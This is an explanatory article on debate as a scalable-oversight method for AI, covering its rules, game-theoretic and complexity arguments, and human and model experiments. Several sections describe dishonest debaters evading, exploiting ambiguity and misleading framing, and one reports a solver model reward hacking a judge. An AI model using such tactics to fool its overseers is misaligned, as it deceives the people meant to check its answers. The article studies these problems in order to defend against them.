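# Can AI debate work when the claims judged are complex, and can proposals be kept simple?

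## How debate lets a weak judge rule on a hard question

In AI safety, debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue over a question before a judge, usually a person, who knows less about it than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the term for techniques that let people give accurate feedback to systems more capable than they are.

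A typical question for the judge is whether an AI program is safe to run. The judge cannot read the program, which may have millions of lines of code or consist largely of numerical weights that nobody can interpret. The program is the proposal, the thing someone wants to adopt, and the statement "this program is safe to run" is the proposition. The judge has to rule only on the proposition, which can be much easier or harder to judge than the proposal is to understand. Anyone with a search function can check whether a million-line program contains a certain word, while it can be very hard to tell whether a ten-line program will ever stop running. A judge who cannot follow the proposal may therefore still rule correctly on the proposition if someone presents the right evidence, and debate is meant to give two AI systems a reason to present it.

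### The rules of the game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic version, which has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
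5. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions in ordinary language for picking the winner, such as the paper's example of choosing whichever debater "said the most useful true thing." OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which accompanied the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury. The jurors could not do the experts' work, but they may be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

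Neither debater has to lie, since each chooses which answer to defend and both may defend the true one. Experimenters often assign one debater a false answer so they can measure how often the honest debater wins, but the method doesn't require this. Debate is mainly a way to train a system. Once the system debates well, a user can ask it a question, take the answer from step 2 and skip the remaining steps.

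Debate grew out of a problem with explanations. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described imagining a model that explains its answers, a second model that explains the explanations, and so on with no clear end. The Go-playing program AlphaGo suggested a solution. If the second model instead looks for flaws in the answer, and the next looks for flaws in that criticism, the series becomes a two-player game, which machine learning had become very good at playing.

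### Why honesty might be the winning strategy

The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

If the claim holds, it shapes what the debaters learn. In an equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose one debater, Alice, defends a false answer and the other, Bob, can reliably refute it. Alice loses and would do better with the true answer, so their strategies are not an equilibrium. If both debaters give the true answer, whichever one switches to a lie will lose, so neither has a reason to switch.

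This reasoning depends on several conditions all holding. The false answer must have a flaw that Bob can find with the effort available. Obfuscated arguments (long arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate) can violate this condition. Bob must also be able to lead the judge to the flaw before the statements run out, and the judge must recognize it when shown. True answers must survive any objection a dishonest opponent can invent. Finally, the debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would meet this last condition by having one model play both sides.

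However, the judge does not have to be right about every conceivable debate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in their *Writeup* of work at OpenAI in late 2019, told judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then accept anything the debaters agree on, and decide the debate on any compelling evidence of a lie. The assumption is false when both debaters lie. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not change optimal play, because a lying debater can always do better by switching to honesty, as long as the judge prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half of the time. They had not worked out how the assumption might affect the training of real models.

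Training is a separate problem, because an equilibrium can exist without any learning process reaching it. Irving and colleagues describe a failure in which both debaters learn to be honest, then lose the skill of exposing lies because they never meet any, and then one of them returns to lying and wins for a while. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires any debate protocol to make honest answers the best strategy for both debaters at equilibrium. This must remain true for debaters with realistic limits on computing power, so that training can reach that equilibrium.

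The 2018 paper did not prove either. As *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes, it mentions that the game is zero-sum but does not formalize or analyze this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later filled part of this gap. It defines the first debater's expected payoff as the probability that the judge accepts that debater's case, and the second debater's as one minus that probability. For any class of questions that has a suitable protocol, the debater arguing for the correct answer can then always secure the larger expected payoff, even with limited computing time. Protocols still differ in how strong an equilibrium they provide. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) aims for a dominant-strategy equilibrium, a demanding kind in which a debater's best strategy stays best whatever the opponent does.

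### One path through the tree of arguments

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater resigns because they see no further statement that could change the judge's mind. The judge's certainty is a poor signal for when to stop, since a judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and sure of Alaska after the third.

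The debate leaves out most of what bears on the choice, including the beaches, the month, and the fact that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of every point, every reply to it, every reply to those replies, and so on. That tree is far too large to show anyone, and the debate follows one path through it.

A single path through a tree of claims can be evidence about the whole tree because the opponent chose it. Beth Barnes explained this in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. One debater has a tree of supporting claims in mind, and the other searches the leaves, the claims at the ends of the branches, for one that is false. If a capable opponent with every incentive to find a false leaf picks one that turns out to be true, the judge has good grounds for thinking that the rest are true too. A win over an opponent who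 misses obvious criticisms proves very little, so Barnes did not regard a single run of a debate as grounds for trusting an answer.

The rules must make a debater lose for abandoning an argument for a new one, so that Alice cannot answer Bob's case for Bali by proposing Hawaii. They must also let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's claims, even when the opponent has made several. Human debating contests instead penalize speakers for leaving points unanswered, so Irving and colleagues expect that judges may need explicit instruction on this rule. A judge may be tempted to keep believing a moving argument after the other debater has shown that a duller one made alongside it was misleading.

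Some questions will be too hard for any debate of reasonable length. The 2018 proposal lets a debater say so, but the debater must then defend that claim like any other. Suppose the question is who wins from a certain board game position, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long to tell. The two then play from that position, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, the question was answerable. The risk is that debaters could win on any question by saying it is too hard to answer, which would make debate useless.

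### Counting primes

In recursive debate, the debaters keep dividing a claim until the judge can check what is left. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). To spare the judge from testing all twenty numbers, the rules require the dishonest debater to split the claim into a count for each half of the range. The honest debater then picks a half to dispute, and the process repeats.

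| Range in dispute | True count | Dishonest count | Dishonest debater's split | Honest debater disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 8 | 9 | 5 up to 10, 4 above | 1 to 10 |
| 1 to 10 | 4 | 5 | 3 up to 5, 2 above | 6 to 10 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 up to 8, 1 above | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 at 9, 0 at 10 | 9 |

Barnes and colleagues stop at the range from 6 to 10, and two more splits narrow the dispute to a single number, 9. The dishonest debater is now committed to claiming that 9 is prime. The judge notices that 9 is 3 times 3, and the honest debater wins.

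At each split, the dishonest debater could put the extra prime in either half, but had to put it in one of them. If the counts for the two halves did not add up to the total, the judge would catch the error by adding them, and if they did add up, at least one count had to be wrong. The best strategy under these rules is to give the true count at the start, because then the count for every half is correct and the opponent has nothing to attack.

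The work that debate saves the judge grows quickly with the size of the question. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to 2^n takes about n splits. For numbers up to about a billion (roughly 2^30), the judge follows thirty splits and tests one number. Counting the primes directly takes much longer, because even the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs a number of steps that grows roughly as 2^(n/2). The final test is quick. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts that in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found a fast method for testing whether a number is prime.

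The same halving works for a long simulation. Alice states the result at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step. The method stops working when the simulation involves chance, because a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues left that problem open.

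### The ladder from P to PSPACE

To determine precisely how much debate can help a weak judge, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a computer program, H, which reads a question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual formal stand-in for "fast enough to be practical." Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes according to the resources needed to solve them, and each statement added to the debate moves the judge up a hierarchy of these classes.

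| Statements | Formula | Class | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Questions the judge can answer alone |
| One | ∃x. H(q, x) | NP | Questions with an answer the judge can check once someone supplies it |
| Two | ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Questions where some statement by Alice survives every reply by Bob |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) | ΣₙP | The same, with n alternating statements |
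| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, …) | PSPACE | Anything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every." The second row means that some x makes H say yes. Sudoku is an example, since filling in the grid can be hard but checking a finished grid is easy. In the third row, Alice picks x to get a yes and Bob picks y to get a no. Alice has a winning move exactly when some x works against every y.

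The last row allows many more rounds, which extends debate much further, to problems in PSPACE. These can take exponentially long to solve, provided the working notes fit in a modest amount of memory. Counting the primes in a huge range is one example, because a program can check the numbers one by one and store only a running total. Finding perfect play in many board games is another. The proof that debate can handle these problems uses a standard theorem, which says that any PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula like the one in that row. Alice takes the ∃ moves and Bob takes the ∀ moves, so Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

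Computer scientists believe that these classes differ, but nobody has proved it even for P and NP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved the corresponding statement for algebraic calculations in November 2026. That result does not settle whether P and NP differ.

A more recent paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge need only read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. Its argument is easiest to see for a computation built from simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, then looks up that gate's output and its two inputs.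 For a computation with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 33 bits for about a billion gates.

These results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that H never makes a mistake, is never biased or tired, and applies the same standard every time. They also assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always play perfectly. In the gate example, Bob's ability to find the one bad gate among a billion is itself an assumption. Irving and colleagues call the argument only an analogy, and they raise doubts about whether people can follow such debates. Still, the analogy shows that a weak judge is not, in principle, a barrier to supervising much stronger systems.

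Later work relaxes some of this. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) treats human judgment as an oracle that the protocol can consult on particular questions, and tries to keep the number of consultations small. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection. The PSPACE argument shows that a winning strategy exists, but debaters in training have to find it without knowing in advance how the judge decides. Lechner and colleagues model this as a learning problem and find cases where opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

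They also find that a judge's errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k extra mistakes. For debate, they construct cases where a learner with a perfect judge makes at most d mistakes, but k wrong verdicts force at least on the order of d times k mistakes. These are worst cases, and real training may behave better, but they show that a judge who is right most of the time doesn't guarantee that the learner will make few mistakes.

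### Very large answers and stand-in judges

Real answers are often too long for a judge to read. Irving and colleagues give the example of a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, a policy in which central banks buy bonds. They propose that each debater commit to a complete answer at the start and then reveal only the parts in dispute. Irving explained the same idea to the Future of Life Institute using the example of a 300-page book. If one debater hides a subtle, malicious argument in the middle of its book, the other can win by pointing to that passage. The best opening move is therefore to write a book with no such passage, and one debate covers the whole book. The same approach works when the question is too long, such as one about an image with ten billion pixels.

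For the AI program, the judge might see a few dozen lines out of a million. The system that displays these lines must guarantee that they come from the program and are unaltered. The method works better for flaws that sit in one place, such as a hidden instruction to delete files, because a debater can point to them.

Human time is the other bottleneck, since training may require far more debates than people can judge. Irving and colleagues propose training a second model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most debates. People would judge a sample, and developers could check how closely the model's verdicts match theirs on the same debates. Barnes told Filan that the model might need updating as the debates improve, because the arguments would start to differ from those it was trained on.

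All of this assumes that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Otherwise, developers would need a judge model about as capable as the debaters, and would have to make it trustworthy before debate could help them. Irving acknowledged this circularity in 2019 and called it unresolved. Buhl and colleagues likewise list good human input, real or simulated, among the assumptions behind their case for debate.

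*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with a model as the judge. The judge was a smaller Google model that stayed unchanged throughout and had not been trained to imitate human verdicts. One debater solved a competition-style mathematics problem and the other criticized the solution. The judge voted eight times, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6%.

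The judge favored wordy arguments, so in early runs the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but it also left the critic too little room for flaws that take longer to explain.

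## What makes a proposition too complex for a judge

Five things can make a proposition too complex for a judge. One is length, though a word limit on critics does harm only when a flaw takes more words than the limit allows to explain. The argument may also use concepts the judge lacks, or depend on many weak pieces of evidence that the judge has to weigh together. It may rest on grounds that are hard to put into words, such as trained intuition. Finally, the proposition may be that no exception exists anywhere, which is hard to establish by searching for one. Real questions often combine several of these difficulties, and debate works much better for some than for others.

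### Length

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three at a time. Each step may be easy to check, but the judge never has the whole argument in mind. In theory, debate with such a judge can still solve any problem in PSPACE, as long as each statement stays reasonably short. Similarly, an amateur can referee a professional game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the score at the end, without knowing why any move was good. But human judges may find this way of judging unnatural and make more mistakes.

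Go suits a judge who sees only a small part of the game at a time, because the board shows almost everything that earlier moves settled. Ordinary arguments have no such record, so a debater could use the word "risk" in one sense in statement 12 and in another in statement 80, and the judge would need the opponent to point this out.

Limits on length also favor some answers over others. Irving and colleagues want short statements partly for security, because they doubt that one short sentence could manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous. Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the paper soon after it appeared, objected that short debates favor qualities that are quick to argue about. If the question asks for a piece of software, and the best reason to prefer one program is an overall design that takes a long time to explain, the debaters will compete on qualities such as size and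 speed instead. Irving agreed that this bias exists, but said it could also be called a bias toward answers people can be confident of. He thought the important question was whether short debates would give misleading answers or only less precise ones.

### Checking 17 million lines without reading them

A long argument can still be checked, as a recent mathematical proof shows. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ, whose zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. It holds that whenever ζ(s) = 0, the real part of s is exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

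The Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that a machine-written draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge considered it unreadable and published only the version in Lean, about 17 million lines long. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. They applied four tests that the mathematics blog Xena had set out in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

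1. The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

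Only the first test requires anyone to understand mathematics, and the statement they have to read fits on one line. Alpöge did not write that statement, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis well before the proof existed. Machines can run the other tests. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks each inference against fixed rules of logic and uses no facts about prime numbers. One independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

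Every term in a formal statement has an exact definition, so a program can check, one step at a time, whether a series of steps leads to that statement. A judge of an informal argument has to decide what the claim means and whether each step is good enough, and confident writing can influence both decisions. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao warned of informal AI proofs that "right or wrong; they will always look convincing."

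Human referees struggle with much shorter proofs. In 1998, two mathematicians announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and ended up "99% sure," according to Xataka. Programs that check proofs have bugs too, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in discovered bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner therefore wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann proof.

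On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked both versions by computer, and both passed. The original proof was therefore far longer than the theorems required.

Neither version is easy to understand. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also offers a draft guide for human readers, but by November 22 the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they had a readable account of why.

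This kind of checking corresponds to the complexity class NP, where someone supplies an object and a program checks all of it, so it needs no opponent. Debate is for propositions where no such object exists, or where nobody could write it down in full. Most everyday questions also lack a formal statement. For example, Irving and colleagues consider whether to interview a job candidate named Eve, given her résumé, and no program could verify the answer from the rules of logic.

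### Concepts the judge does not have

Without a formal proof, even a single step can be hard to judge. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. The judge does not know what most of these words mean, so the debaters continue until their dispute comes down to one small inference, such as the step from the first three of these statements to the fourth:

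1. A certain forgetful functor has the free functor from **Set** to **Group** as its left adjoint.
2. There is only one forgetful functor of this kind.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from **Set** to **Group**.

The terms come from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. Alice accepts the first three statements and denies the fourth. The judge can rule for Bob without knowing what a functor is, because the inference has a familiar form. For example, if a prize goes to the mayor's mother, the town has one mayor, and a person has one mother, then the prize has one winner. Alice also cannot keep changing which statement she rejects, because she began by identifying the *first* mistake.

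Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, with good reason, because it leaves out a qualification. Left adjoints are unique only "up to isomorphism," which means that there can be several, all with the same structure. The omission does little harm here, but a judge who has never heard of adjoints cannot tell a harmless omission from one that ruins the argument. The judge checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises and relies on the debaters to object to a bad premise. Irving and colleagues raise the same concern when they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw, without the opponent pointing it out.

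This kind of judging works best for concepts that people can handle mechanically. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and even simplified a proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze without fully understanding it. The Lean software tracked which statements followed from which. Much human reasoning depends on concepts that nobody has formalized, so a judge has no mechanical procedure for deciding, for example, whether a plan is reckless.

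An argument can also depend on a method of reasoning new to the judge. Someone who has never learned about probability cannot check an argument that uses it, so a debater would first have to convince them that the method is sound. Irving and colleagues suggest that more advanced arguments may need methods unfamiliar to everyone alive today, and that it might be impossible to convince a judge to trust them.

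In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a small trial with human debaters. Two people who knew quantum computing debated whether quantum computers can efficiently solve every problem in NP. The judge had some technical background but none in quantum computing. A debater who gives a false definition of NP loses quickly, because the opponent can point the judge to Wikipedia. A debater who claims that quantum computers can do this has to name an algorithm, and the dispute can then narrow to algebra that the judge can check.

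Early in the trial, the judge also slightly misunderstood how Irving, the honest debater, had framed the question. Nobody corrected this, so the honest side appeared to have the harder case for the rest of the debate. Irving concluded that judges may need to interact more with the debaters, so that the debaters know what the judge is thinking. But this would also tell a dishonest debater more about which of the judge's biases to exploit. This was one informal trial, so larger experiments are needed to establish how well judges cope with unfamiliar concepts.

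### Many weak pieces of evidence

The rule that a debater can win by refuting a single claim suits arguments in which every step must hold, but it works much less well for arguments made of many weak clues, none of which matters much alone. If Alice offers twenty such clues and Bob shows that one is worthless, the other nineteen may still make her answer very likely.

Irving and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point. Bob can then attack a weak point only if Alice has overstated her confidence in it. They add that this needs testing, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

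Wei Dai objected that the rule still favors the attacker. Alice has limited time, so her confidence estimates will contain errors. If she is honest and well calibrated, they will be too high about as often as they are too low. Bob can pick half of her points, spend twice as long on each as she did, and attack the most inflated estimate he finds.

Suppose Alice gives confidence levels for twenty claims, and her errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, her largest overestimate will be about 9 percentage points. The more evidence she offers, the larger her worst overestimate is likely to be, so a thorough case gives Bob a larger error to attack than a thin one. This puts an answer that needs many weak arguments at a disadvantage, even when it is true.

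Alice could defend herself by showing that she reasoned as well as anyone could in the time available. Wei Dai noted that the judge would then need a standard for good reasoning under limited resources, which is a hard problem in itself.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, replied that he was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could prevent this cherry-picking. He also thought that a machine learning system might not need one, because developers could train a model to predict how a debate on each subquestion would turn out, and use those predictions directly instead of letting Bob choose one point to stand for all of them. He suspected that this would be a good idea in practice. But he did not work out the mechanism, and using predictions would work only if they were accurate.

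Someone also has to combine the evidence. Irving and colleagues propose that one debater summarize all of it and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition. It is less clear what happens when the pieces interact. For example, two witnesses count for less if one heard the story from the other.

Some evidence is enormous but simple to combine. Irving's example is the average height of everyone in the world. If the debaters repeatedly halve the population, as in the prime-counting game, they need about 33 splits to get from eight billion people to one. They also need to describe each group in a way the judge understands.

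Irving suggested a much shorter debate that uses chance. Alice claims an average height c. The debaters then pick a person at random, whose height is h, and Alice pays a penalty of (c − h)². Her expected penalty is

(c − μ)² + σ²

where μ is the true average and σ² is the variance, a measure of how much heights differ from person to person. Alice cannot change σ², so her best claim is c = μ. The debate takes two steps however large the population is. One person's height is very weak evidence about the average, though, so a judge who sees a single draw learns little about whether Alice was right. The method works mainly as an incentive, over many rounds of training.

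### Grounds that resist statement

Irving thought predictions based on intuition were harder to debate. For example, a forecaster who has studied years of weather records might predict rain tomorrow because it feels likely. Machine learning systems are very good at this kind of pattern matching, but it doesn't produce smaller claims that an opponent could dispute. Irving had some ideas for including such intuitions in a debate but called the problem unresolved. If debate cannot use them, systems trained by debate may be less capable than systems trained in other ways, and developers will have less reason to use debate.

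One response is that good reasons can usually be found and stated. Irving said in the same interview that there is probably no "magic" in decision making, and that he would expect a very smart person with a better way to decide something to be able to explain it somehow. He admitted that the explanation might be a rationalization rather than how the person actually reached the answer. This may not matter to a judge, since a good argument supports its conclusion whatever led the debater to it. But an honest debater whose real grounds are sound can lose if the grounds it states are weak.

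Another response is to do without such answers. Irving and colleagues argue that a system whose answers nobody can explain may be more capable but less trustworthy, and that it may be worth waiting for one that can explain itself. For the weather, a judge could also look at the forecaster's past record, but a past record is little help when a question arises only once or when a single wrong answer would do too much damage.

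### Claims that no exception exists

Irving illustrated a weakness of short debates with a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists. The other debater could win by pointing to the swan, which the judge would easily recognize, but may be too weak to find it. The false claim then wins, even though the judge has made no error in reasoning.

How much the judge should learn from the opponent's failure to produce a counterexample depends on how good the opponent is at searching. Suppose the judge initially thinks a black swan is as likely to exist as not. If the opponent would find an existing swan 90% of the time, not producing one lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%. If the opponent would find it only 10% of the time, the probability falls to about 47%. The debate transcript could be identical in both cases, so the judge needs separate evidence of how well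 the opponent searches.

The opposite claim, that a black swan exists, is much easier to support because its defender can win by producing one, so it matters which debater has to search. Making the debaters equally strong does not solve the problem, since both may be unable to find the exception.

The Riemann hypothesis is also a claim that no exception exists. The zeta function has infinitely many zeros, so no search could examine them all. A proof would derive the result for every zero at once from general principles. A proposition such as "this program is safe to run" also fails if there is a single serious exception, but it has no agreed formal statement to prove.

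### Admitting ignorance

Debate does not have to answer every question. A debater may plead ignorance, as in the 100-move game, if the debaters don't know the answer or the debate is too short to establish it. The debater then has to defend that plea.

In the vacation example, Alice could claim that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare with confidence. Bob then has to name an advantage of Bali that decides the comparison. If Alice can answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge cannot weigh against it, her claim of ignorance stands. Otherwise, Bob has shown that the comparison was possible.

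An argument that could go on for a long time justifies ignorance only when its long lines affect the answer. Professional games of Go, for example, rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed artificial games of over 10⁴⁷ moves. Those artificial games do not make an ordinary position impossible to evaluate, because good players would never enter them.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which one player wants a high final score, the other wants a low one, and the debate allows only two moves. The question is whether best play leads to a score of 4 or less. In the first game, the answer is yes because the player who wants a low score can steer toward an ending worth 4 or 2 within two moves. Nobody can justify claiming ignorance, even though some lines of play are longer. In the second game, the true score is 5, but establishing it takes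 three moves. The player who wants a low score can avoid the longer line only by accepting a worse ending, worth 10. The opponent can therefore show that two moves do not settle the question.

A debater can justify ignorance about random processes in a similar way. If Alice presents a plausible simulation to support her answer, Bob can present an equally plausible one that supports a different action. This is evidence that individual simulations cannot settle the question. But a dishonest Bob might use the same tactic against a perfectly representative simulation.

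Irving and colleagues write that "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Someone who learns that a question is unresolved can look for more evidence, ask something easier or decide not to act, but someone who believes a lie has no reason to do any of these and may act on it with confidence. The judge's verdict is also the training signal, so a lie that wins makes the system more likely to lie again. But ignorance is harmless only if people respond to it with caution. If they are going to adopt a proposal unless someone proves it dangerous, "I don't know" can lead them to adopt a dangerous one, just as a false assurance would.

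The judge can also look for signs that a debate has not settled the question. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind near the end, the debate was too short or the question was too hard.

Developers can easily notice when debaters plead ignorance too often, but the opposite error is much harder to detect. If Alice answers confidently when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob cannot win by pointing this out, the debate will look like one she deserved to win.

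## Long arguments whose flaw neither debater can find

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. A physicist paid according to how good an answer looks to a layperson has little reason to get it right. The team reasoned that if no set of rules could get human experts to give a layperson honest answers, it would probably be hard to get them from AI systems with superhuman expertise.

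Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and the meltwater weighs as much as the cube did, apart from a trace of air.) Two people who understood the problem debated it, one defending the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. A judge who knew less physics picked the winner. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

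The early debates did not work reliably. Debaters took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time, for judges hired online, who tended to rush. The team then switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates were still unreliable.

### Evasion, framing and ambiguity

In free text, the dishonest debater could often stop the honest one from steering the argument to the flaw. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still be the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question. Reading more carefully would not necessarily have helped the judge. Barnes told Filan that judging such a debate is like listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The physicists can tell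 which mistake to look into, but a listener who doesn't understand the problem cannot.

The team therefore replaced free text with recursive debate, as in the prime-counting game. In each round, each debater made two to four short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round covered only one disputed objection. Later rules also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing which dispute to pursue. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is regains those points by reaching it, while a dishonest debater who keeps choosing irrelevant disputes loses points.

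Dishonest debaters could also mislead with claims that were all true, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way. This worked best when the honest debater only attacked and never presented a case, so the new rules had both debaters present a case and attack the other's at the same time. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) described a further rule, which added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything claimed so far. The honest debater could then dispute what the claims implied, even if no single claim was false.

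Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, floating in a tub of water, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. The tub would overflow if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, but it does not increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim being challenged, and the honest debater often couldn't explain the switch within the character limit.

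The team's solution was cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it cannot choose whichever meaning would help its side. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater challenges the step from greater displacement to spilled water. If it answers that the air is included, the honest debater points out that the air escapes and does not sink. If the copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

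Researchers can't copy a person, so the human debates needed substitutes for cross-examining a copy of a debater. In one version, a debater who gave an unexpected answer under questioning had to return to the original statement, settle on a meaning and replay the debate from there. In theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions.

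The scoring also had to change, because debaters are often unsure of their claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards the better guess, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano adopted a score based on the logarithm of the stated probability. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points on the honest one when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

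In August 2020, Barnes invited people who were good at physics and deception to try to beat trained honest debaters under these rules (*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*). The judges had five minutes to read the final round. They had all passed a critical reasoning test and got at least one easy physics question wrong, which showed that the problems would be hard for them.

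### Knowing that a conclusion is false

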